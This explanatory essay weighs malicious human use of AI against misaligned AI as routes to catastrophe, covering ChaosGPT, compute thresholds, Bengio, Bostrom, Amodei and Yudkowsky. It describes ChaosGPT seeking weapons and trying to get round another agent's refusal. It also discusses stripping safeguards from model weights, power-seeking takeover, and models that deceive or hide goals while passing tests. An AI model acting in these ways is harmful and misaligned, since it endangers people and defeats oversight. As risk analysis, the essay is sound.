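# Malicious actors and harmful AI: who could build it, and how far computing power limits them

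## What deliberate harm with AI means, and the four ways to obtain a capable system

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. Common examples are fraud, fake images and cyberattacks. Researchers and governments also worry that a person, group, company or state could use AI to cause a catastrophe, meaning millions of deaths, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent seizure of power. Researchers disagree about whether malicious people are more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI systems that acquire harmful goals nobody gave them. Building the most capable systems takes more computing power than most organisations could ever buy, and researchers also disagree about how much protection this provides.

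A small case from April 2023 contains most of the elements of deliberate harm with AI. A developer posted a video of ChaosGPT, an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers) instructed to destroy humanity. The developer built it from Auto-GPT, a free program released a few days earlier. Auto-GPT runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out with tools such as web search, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the developer gave the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its other goals were world domination, chaos, the manipulation of humanity and immortality.

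According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapon, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device of 1961, and started a second agent to research weapons further. The second agent replied that it was concerned only with peace, and when ChaosGPT's attempts to get round this failed, it went back to searching. Its only effect on the world was two posts on a Twitter account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, attributed the failure to a lack of both intelligence and means in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*. None of ChaosGPT's tools gave it access to a weapon, and the model could not plan a way to get one. This is evidence only about the models of spring 2023.

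The developer needed no computing power for training, because OpenAI had already trained the model and sold access to it. The Center for AI Safety says the model was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, while The Decoder says it was the older GPT-3.5. Either was cheap to use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) puts the price of 750 words from GPT-3.5 at a fifth of a cent. GPT-4 cost about six cents for the same amount.

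### Sorting the risks by who intends the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sorts AI risks into four areas by which party, if any, is the adversary. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm that its developer did not want, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without the information to predict it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

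Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad technical sense. They count a harmful output as misaligned if its cause lies inside the system or its training and the system could in principle predict the harm. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, but nobody had told it about the funeral, they count the joke as a mistake. They expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to keep severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and they leave structural risks to new norms and institutions, so they concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

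Both of those definitions measure harm against the developer's intent, so they don't cover developers who intend harm. If a developer builds a system to kill people and it does, under DeepMind's wording this is neither misuse nor misalignment, because the developer got what he intended. That wording suits a company thinking about the abuse of its own products, but a study of malicious actors has to consider malicious developers too. A wider definition includes them by treating misuse as harm that a human intends and uses an AI system to cause, whoever built the system. Anderljung and Hazell use nearly the same definition, and exclude accidents and incompetence. Misalignment is then an AI system's pursuit of goals that neither its developers nor its users intended. A malicious actor is a person, group, company or state that intends serious harm to others, rather than one that is careless or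 mistaken.

A decade before DeepMind's scheme, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put malicious builders in their own category. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous systems by whether the danger arises before or after release and by its cause: deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, or the system's independent self-modification. Deliberate danger before release includes military robots, cyberweapons, criminal software, and sabotage by anyone with access, even a janitor. After release, it includes hacking a safe system or simply ordering it to do harm.

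Yampolskiy holds that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, and *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) repeats the claim. His reason is that a designer who wants harm can include every flaw that other designers produce by accident. He adds that when the harm is intended, critics can't use the common reply that the supposed dangers of AI are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. Both points seem right, but they only concern how bad such a system could be. To rank deliberate harm above misalignment, we would also need to know how many such designers exist and whether any of them could build a capable system.

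Later classifications keep the distinction. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used Yampolskiy's scheme as the starting point for sorting those risks by cause. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, separates malicious use from malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Center for AI Safety lists malicious use separately from "rogue AIs", which escape human control. It classifies ChaosGPT as malicious use because a person chose its dangerous goal.

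### Compute, weights and models

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs example after example through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time so that the outputs fit the data better. The result is a model, and whoever has its weights can run and alter it. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to predict the next word of an answer.

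Compute is the computing power that training or inference uses. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) explains the difference between the two terms.

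US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that no publicly known model had reached that figure when they wrote. The order also covered clusters of chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running continuously at full speed, would reach the reporting threshold for models in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or a little under twelve days. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, because a specialised system can be dangerous with far less compute than a general one.

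A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so newer models can quickly overtake a frontier model.

One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI compute now goes to inference, which is the work of generating answers for all users. For someone with a single harmful purpose, only the cost of his own answers matters, and that was all ChaosGPT's developer paid for.

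### Train, take, adapt or rent

An actor who wants a capable system can train one, take or download an existing system's weights, adapt one, or rent access to one. Each route has a different obstacle.

Compute is the main limit on training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which few organisations can afford. It also takes data, algorithms and skilled people. Better algorithms lower the cost by getting more capability from the same compute (algorithmic efficiency).

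The owner's control over a model's finished weights limits who can obtain them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others guard them, so a thief has to defeat their security. Either way, the new holder needs enough hardware to run the model, but not to train it. Anderljung and Hazell stress in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer cannot undo publication, even if severe harm follows.

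Adaptation means training an existing model a little further for a new purpose, and it is limited mostly by skill and suitable data. It normally takes much less compute than the original training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes an exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose adaptation took about twice the compute of its first training. Adaptation matters to malicious actors because developers use training, filters and account checks as safeguards to stop their models from helping with harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can often remove such safeguards.

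Renting a model is cheap at small scale, as the ChaosGPT prices show, but it requires the provider's permission. The customer sends requests to a model on the provider's machines and never holds the weights, so the provider can filter answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. How well these checks work depends on the provider's willingness and ability to run them, and OpenAI's service did process the instruction to destroy humanity.

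Compute therefore directly limits only one of the four routes. It limits the other three indirectly, because someone with a great deal of compute must first have trained the model. After that, access depends on whether the model's owner is able and willing to keep it from malicious actors.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a criminal sends an agent to extort money from one company, and the agent also shuts down a region's hospitals. The extortion is misuse, because he intended it. The unintended damage to the hospitals is misalignment if the agent was pursuing a goal he had not set, or a mistake if it had no information that the hospitals shared a network with the company. Auto-GPT's makers warned users that its "continuous mode", in which the agent keeps going by itself, might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize", according to The Quint's *There's an AI Bot Named ChaosGPT*. Shah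 and colleagues accept that real events will mix their four areas, and recommend combining the defences for each. Such mixing makes it harder to compare misuse and misalignment as routes to catastrophe. When a harm needs both a malicious actor and an unintended goal, an estimate that counts it under only one will understate the other.

A state may build an AI weapon and call it defensive, but states call most of their weapons defensive, so the label doesn't settle whether the state is a malicious actor. Yampolskiy considers distinguishing a "malevolent AI" from a merely better weapon an important unsolved problem, and notes that a system that works exactly as one society wishes may look malevolent to another. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that "harmful" is a political word and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Judging by intent gives a partial answer.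 A government that plans to use the weapon for conquest or massacre is a malicious actor, whatever it calls the weapon. One that holds it only to deter attack intends harm only if it is attacked, and probably falls outside the definition until its plans change. However, outsiders can seldom see those plans, and a new government can inherit the weapon and be less restrained in using it.

Someone who believes that AI ought to replace humanity may feel no hatred and may think the outcome good, but if he sets out to bring about people's deaths or subjection, he still intends serious harm. In the nearest case in the literature, which is milder, Yampolskiy imagines activists who help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory because they sincerely believe that all intelligent beings should be free. If they expect nobody to get hurt, they are mistaken rather than malicious, and whatever the system then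 does in pursuit of its own goals is misalignment. Someone who argues for a peaceful replacement over many generations, with everyone's consent, is not a malicious actor either.

### The chain from intent to catastrophe

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain: an actor acquires the capability, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Their chain starts with someone who already wants to misuse AI. The dispute over malicious actors has to start earlier, with motive, because one side doubts that many people want a catastrophe.

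The risk of deliberate harm grows with the number of actors who could cause it. The Center for AI Safety points out that once a system can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it. If *n* actors each have an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten actors with a chance of one in 10,000 each give a total of about 0.1 per cent, and a thousand give about 9.5 per cent. In practice, their chances are probably not independent, because a single leaked model could equip all thousand and a single good defence could stop them all.

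Three things must therefore happen before a malicious actor causes a catastrophe with AI. A person or group must want to cause the harm, obtain a system capable of it by one of the four routes, and succeed against people defending themselves, who may have AI systems of their own.

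## The case that people who intend harm are a main danger

The argument is that among billions of people there are always a few who would kill as many others as they could, and mostly they have failed because they lacked the means. If AI systems give enough people the means, someone will eventually use them.

Many people who build AI share this worry. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost every AI leader the outlet asks in private most fears a deliberately made pathogen that spreads too fast to stop. Axios calls this scenario plausible but not likely. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with senior figures from Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter asking for more safeguards against biological weapons made with AI.

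Axios also reports a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Respondents put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12 per cent, and gave the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both estimates assume that people try to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so a bad cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The survey is good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but not that they expect millions of deaths or fear malicious people more than misaligned systems.

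### Bengio's argument from a public recipe

Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) sets out the argument premise by premise. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks. He defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity.

His first premise is that human-level machine intelligence is possible, because brains are biological machines. He argues that anyone who rejects this must believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it doesn't consist of computations other hardware could run. His second premise is that a machine that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because computers have advantages over brains. Copies of one system can pool what each has learned, and a computer can read the whole internet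 fairly quickly. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips like those used to train leading models in 2023 drew about a million watts.

From these premises he infers that somebody could build a superintelligent system, one smarter than humans in all areas, that pursues goals. Engineers already train goal-directed systems by rewarding them for successful actions. If people can set the goals in ordinary language, almost anyone could give such a system a harmful one. The system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed human well-being. So once researchers know the principles for building superintelligence, somebody could build a rogue system.

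Bengio then considers the objection that nobody may actually build a rogue AI, even if somebody could. He replies, in a passage headed "Genocidal Humans", that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for a person with "the appropriate technical skills and means" to build one in order to destroy humanity or a part of it. The motive might be anger at injustice, racial or religious hatred, or psychosis. Such people do limited damage today because they are somewhat rare and because individuals seldom have the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, and then one or a few such people would be enough. Bengio contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise to make and destroys only a city or region.

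He accepted that no AI system in 2023 was powerful enough for this. He also thought that technical progress on safety would not remove the danger, because knowing how to build a safe superintelligence doesn't stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

Since then Bengio has shifted his emphasis twice. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he listed help for terrorists among the future risks but gave much more attention to loss of human control. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The new evidence he meant included early signs of deception by AI models, while the report also stressed a heightened threat of new biological weapons. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people using AI to concentrate power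 was probably more likely than loss of control.

Bengio made this second change because he believes he has found a way to prevent unintended loss of control. His design, called Scientist AI, learns to estimate what is true, whereas current models learn to imitate and please people. The design is still unproven at scale, and if it fails, he loses his reason for ranking loss of control lower. But he told Wiblin that even if it works, its guarantees will not cover "something bad by bad people". Somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

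### Where the one person would come from

Bengio's argument requires at least one person with both the wish and the means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if enough people have the means, at least one of them will almost certainly have the wish too. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any one person would have a small chance of wanting to use it, out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what would happen. Across a whole population, enough people would want to use it that hundreds of cities would be destroyed.

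Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. His hypothesis is that continued technical progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and at global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much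 on governance as the solution.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that when many people have access to a dangerous technology such as AI, "it only takes one individual" to cause significant devastation. They suggest that this person might be a sociopath or psychopath (about 3 per cent of the population, by their figure), a worker who has lost their livelihood to automation and wants revenge, or someone who thinks that AI should displace humanity. For the last group, they quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

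This list is weaker evidence than it looks. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, and almost none of them ever attempt mass murder, so the trait by itself predicts very little. Sutton's remark is an opinion about the future, which is very different from a plan to hurt anyone. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is also a judgement rather than a measurement. The record of groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is better evidence that the motive exists.

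### Motive, ability and restraint

Few people have come close to causing a catastrophe, which is puzzling if thousands would like to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on his own site in January 2026, that this is because large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and the two may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the biologist's ability.

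Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation. A model that can guide an average person through a long technical process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give the loner an expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint. Unlike Bengio's, this version of the argument doesn't require a rogue superintelligence. It applies even if the system is entirely obedient, and Amodei begins by supposing that researchers have solved the problem of AI pursuing its own goals.

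One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei replies that this is a selection effect, because only able people can carry out a difficult attack, whatever the relation between ability and motive in the wider population. He points to school shootings, which need little skill, as a sign of what happens when ability is no obstacle. His reply is logically sound, but it only makes the education figures compatible with his view. It doesn't show that the correlation exists, or how many would-be killers are held back only by lack of skill.

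Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not carry out biological attacks even if they become able to. Such an attack takes months of patient work, could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening immediately once the ability is widespread. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and because ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have shown plenty of patience. He adds that even if the motive is extremely rare, it "only has to materialize once".

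Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is a company's estimate about its own products, and a tripled chance can still be very small. Still, the estimate suggests that the skill barrier had begun to fall before any model reached the level Bengio's argument requires.

### The many-actors calculation

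Bostrom's and Amodei's arguments both depend on combining small chances. If *N* independent people or groups can cause a catastrophe with AI, and each has a chance *q* of trying and succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, the formula given earlier.

Nobody knows the true value of *q*, so the table uses the earlier illustrative figure of 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and extends it to ten years.

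| Capable actors (*N*) | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly *N* times *q*, so doubling either number doubles the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they call the chance of an engineered pandemic proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people already have both.

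That estimate gives a rough check on *q*. If each of those 30,000 people had a one in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one in any given year would be about 95 per cent, and no such attack has happened. For skilled people, then, *q* must be far below one in 10,000, as Amodei's account of the contented biologist would predict. For the less skilled people whom AI might add to the total, *q* could be higher, because more of them want to do harm, or lower, because fewer would complete the work. Multiplying today's risk per person by the future number of capable people assumes that these two differences cancel out.

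Limits on compute reduce both numbers. If every actor had to train his own frontier model, *N* would shrink to a few companies and states. Their *q* would probably be lower too, since a project of that size needs many employees, any of whom might refuse or report it. Someone who obtains a finished model avoids most of this barrier, but with few chips he can run only a few copies, which lowers his chance of success against better-equipped defenders. If limits on compute cut *N* from 1,000 to 10 and *q* from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the yearly risk would fall from 9.5 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

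Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause a catastrophe, would reduce the risk from technologies that make destruction very easy by only 5 or 10 per cent. He assumes great uncertainty about how many such people a catastrophe would take, perhaps one or perhaps thousands, with each power of ten about equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, the residual would fall below it in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. By the same reasoning, a compute limit that halved the number of capable actors would achieve little, while one that cut it a thousandfold could remove most of the risk.

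*N* can also rise sharply without malice. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several research groups that each hold a biological AI model and must decide whether to publish it. If one group thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, it can publish without the others' agreement, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. Once the model was published, a limit on compute that had kept *N* at 10 would no longer do so.

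Assuming independence can make the estimated risk too low or too high. Amodei notes that mass murderers copy one another, with serial killing common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings becoming more common later. One successful attack could therefore raise *q* for everyone else. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that a shared defence would stop all attackers, the total risk cannot exceed 10 per cent, however large *N* becomes.

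### The destroyer's advantage

A company that sells an AI system has to make it capable and keep it under control, but someone who wants everyone dead doesn't need the control. He can ignore alignment research, skip the tests and leave out the safeguards, and if the system escapes him, it may still do what he hoped. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that releasing a powerful enough uncontrolled agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to harm people. If safety turns out to be slow and difficult, someone like this could act years before a careful developer thought it responsible to proceed.

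Leaving out safeguards would save a malicious developer more time than money. Amodei says that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Saving that much could make a frontier model affordable only for someone who was already close to affording one.

The advantage also belongs to very few people, because only someone willing to see everyone die, himself and his friends included, can be indifferent to control. A dictator who wants to rule needs a system that obeys him, and so does a terrorist who wants to kill one group and spare another. Perhaps the closest real example of such indifference is Aum Shinrikyo, which according to Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to bring about the end of the world.

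Someone who wants to destroy humanity may also need more control over an AI system than the argument suggests. If he releases it without instructions, it is dangerous only if powerful AI tends to harm people when nobody controls it. People worried about misalignment make the same claim, so anyone who doubts it should also doubt this part of the case. If he instead orders the system to destroy humanity, it has to keep pursuing that goal through a long and difficult plan. It doesn't have to be safe for others, but it probably does have to do what he asks. ChaosGPT couldn't even get its own second agent to cooperate.

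### Whether a recipe is enough

Bengio's first two premises are the least doubtful. Few scientists dispute that machines could in principle match human intelligence, and Amodei's version of the case doesn't require them to surpass it by much, if at all. History also supports the premise that a recipe will become public. Bostrom describes how rediscovery, leaks and spies would have made it hard to keep an easily built nuclear bomb secret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States used its own, and according to Bostrom it would have taken only a year or two longer without espionage.

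However, the nuclear case suggests that having the recipe for a weapon doesn't easily lead to having the weapon. Only nine states possessed nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and he knew of no credible case of a terrorist group with one. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Advanced chips and the power to run them are a similar obstacle to training a frontier model. Bengio's contrast with the bomb therefore doesn't yet hold for training, which also takes huge capital and expertise. His wording allows for this, since he requires the builder to have "means" and says the danger grows especially if many people can get the hardware.

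The comparison with uranium fails in one important respect, because each new bomb needs its own uranium, but a trained model can be copied without further training. Bengio wrote in 2023 that if hardware kept getting cheaper, any hacker could probably add his own instructions to an open-source model. Amodei assumes an even easier route, in which the malicious person rents the system and owns no special hardware. In both cases, he doesn't need to know how to build a model, because he can use an existing one. The premise is more convincing when restated as the claim that one malicious person is a danger once a sufficiently capable model is available to him.

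According to Axios, anyone can adapt an open model in private, beyond the reach of regulators, but frontier models are much more likely to have the compute to create something new. Bostrom's general rule is that restricting materials works well when they are scarce and not at all when they are everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his thought experiment. The compute needed for frontier training is scarce, but single computers are common, so the protection from restricting compute depends on how small and cheap a dangerous model can become.

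### Whether one is enough

Bostrom's examples show that one person isn't always enough to cause a catastrophe. The number of successful attacks it takes depends on how far the damage from each one spreads. He imagines a technology that would let five semi-skilled people make a small nuclear bomb after a year's work. Most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

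The danger from a malicious person with a powerful AI system also depends on what systems everyone else has. By the time such a person obtains one, governments and companies will probably have stronger ones, which matters a great deal in a contest for power. An AI released to take over the world would have to gain money, computers and influence while better-equipped opponents tried to stop it, and a single weak actor would probably lose. Amodei reasons similarly when he says that he fears large actors most for seizing power, where the winner has to overcome everyone else, and small ones for destruction.

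Having stronger AI systems helps defenders less if the damage spreads before they can respond. Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker, because a pathogen spreads by itself while detection and vaccination have to be organised for huge numbers of people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. A defender's AI might design a vaccine in days, but factories would still have to make it and health services deliver it. Amodei is more hopeful that defence can keep up with cyberattacks, which he also thinks are much less likely to kill people.

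Bengio's claim that one is enough is therefore most plausible for a pathogen, the danger AI leaders most often name to Axios. It is least plausible for the scenario he wrote about, in which a lone builder's rogue AI must defeat everyone else's, unless that AI can use a weapon that the stronger systems can't quickly defend against.

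## The case that unintended AI goals are the greater danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it makes almost no difference who builds the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the builders of a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Nobody yet knows how to give such a system the goals its builder wants, so any builder, kind or cruel, would get a system that pursues something else. If they are right, Bengio's genocidal builder adds little to the danger, because a well-meaning company would cause the same disaster.

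### Why the builder's intentions might not matter

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common argument that responsible people should win the race to superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they write that AI researchers are "flying blind" and that an AI doesn't simply acquire the preferences of whoever is closest to it. They add that it doesn't help if the builders promise to be careful.

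Their reason is the way engineers make AI systems. Programmers write the instructions in an ordinary program, so they can find and correct faulty ones. Soares agreed with his interviewer, Yascha Mounk, that faults like the Y2K bug, which came from the way older software stored dates, are fixable, and that AI is much harder to understand and control. Developers can check a trained model's outputs, but they can't reliably read its goals from its weights, and many different goals could produce the same outputs. A system might therefore pass every test and still pursue unintended goals once it is powerful enough to ignore its developers.

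An AI system's goals can be dangerous without being hostile. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain this with the instrumental convergence thesis, an older idea from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire power and resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. It also has a reason to take control from humanity if it can do so with little effort or risk, because people might otherwise interfere.

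Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections. The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power is often no more useful for a goal than moderate power, and that taking over the world has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that some goals have no natural limit. A system told to "maximize pleasure" can always use more resources, unlike one told to "have fun tonight." The second objection is that an AI may act on a collection of habits learned in training rather than on one overall goal. They answer that such a system could still learn to plan, and that training could reward power-seeking habits.

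They present the argument as credible rather than proven, and say that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also accept that a system that has limited goals or relies on habits may be less inclined to seek extreme power. This concession weakens the claim that the builder's intentions don't matter. If some designs are safer than others, builders can choose a safer one because they care about other people or the worst one because they want a catastrophe.

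Other critics accept that the danger is real but doubt that disaster is certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case that it is more than 98 per cent likely. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

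Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that AI could help terrorists. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares calls bioterrorism a real issue but says that sensible measures against it differ greatly from those needed against superintelligence. He has watched colleagues in Washington campaign on AI-assisted terrorism for years, and says that, as far as he can tell, this campaigning has done nothing to prevent superintelligence.

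### The order of arrival

The high cost of training gives a second reason to rank unintended goals above malice. The argument has five steps.

1. The organisations that spend the most on training reach each new level of capability first, because more compute buys more capability.
2. At present those organisations are mostly companies that want to sell AI, and none of them wants mass death.
3. At some level of capability, systems escape human control unless their developers have solved the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it.
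4. The first system to reach that level will therefore belong to a developer who meant no harm.
5. If its escape causes a catastrophe, that happens before any malicious actor can afford to train a system as capable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given AI capability halves every year. A malicious actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then reach it about 6.6 years after the leader, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 100. If the leader lost control of its AI within a year of reaching that capability, the malicious actor would never get the chance to build a comparable system.

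The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). OpenAI's founders had just said they would share their AI with everyone, and the journalist Steven Levy had asked them whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander wrote that if he heard that Dr. Evil had used a superintelligent AI, he would "cry tears of joy", because he did not expect anybody to have usable control over the first one. He suggested considering instead a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

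In Alexander's race, unlike in the book's argument, Dr. Good can succeed if he has enough time, so the builder's character does matter, though patience matters more than kindness. Dr. Amoral is careless rather than malicious, and a well-meaning company under commercial pressure could easily behave the same way.

The argument fails if the leaders keep control of their systems. They would then reach the dangerous level without disaster, costs would keep falling, and the actor with a hundredth of their budget would get there a few years later. He could copy their methods of control and have an obedient weapon, or leave those methods out and release a system that nobody controls. The leaders would have had those years to prepare defences, but the threat would remain.

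A halt by the leading companies could have a similar result. Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole world to stop building towards superintelligence, and think this might not be very hard. But if only the leading companies stop, while chips and algorithms keep improving, less careful builders will catch up, and a malicious one could eventually be the first to reach the dangerous level. To Yudkowsky and Soares, it would still make no difference who that builder was. But it would matter a great deal to whoever had to enforce the halt, because a company that wants to stay in business is easier to deter than someone who wants to kill everyone.

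Deliberate harm could also come before harm from misalignment. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that people will be able to do great harm on purpose with systems too weak to raise the alignment problem, so the world has to survive those systems before it faces that problem. On this account, anyone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 15 per cent implicitly assumes that the world will solve the problem of deliberate harm. Amodei's scenario of a loner with an obedient model fits this objection well, and the loner's small budget may not delay him much, because he can rent the model.

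Leading developers are likely to build superintelligence before terrorists can, so there is good reason to expect that a leading developer will be the first to lose control of it. But that doesn't suggest that a plague made with a weaker AI system is less likely than such a loss of control, or that it would come later.

### Why obedience helps a malicious owner

Work on alignment may reduce the danger from an AI's own goals but increase the danger from people who misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, while an aligned one does what its owner wants, which might be to take control from everyone else. A would-be dictator needs a system that obeys him, because he has to rely on it through a long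 series of steps.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that an aligned AGI is open to misuse by definition, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, replying that it depends on whose goals the system shares. The system gives no weight to anyone outside that group, so members can use it against outsiders. If the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders, and Friederich's argument fails. But a company or a government has strong incentives to align the system with a much smaller group, consisting of itself and perhaps its customers.

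Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to attempt a takeover but too unreliable to run a dictator's plan. Or it might obey long enough to commit one catastrophic act and then follow its own goals, which would combine both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where the system shares *A*'s present goals, from dynamic alignment, where the system's goals change with *A*'s. A dictator who turns against his allies after a year in power needs a system that changes its aims when he does. A statically aligned system would be less useful to him, but it may itself become dangerous once it no longer shares his goals.

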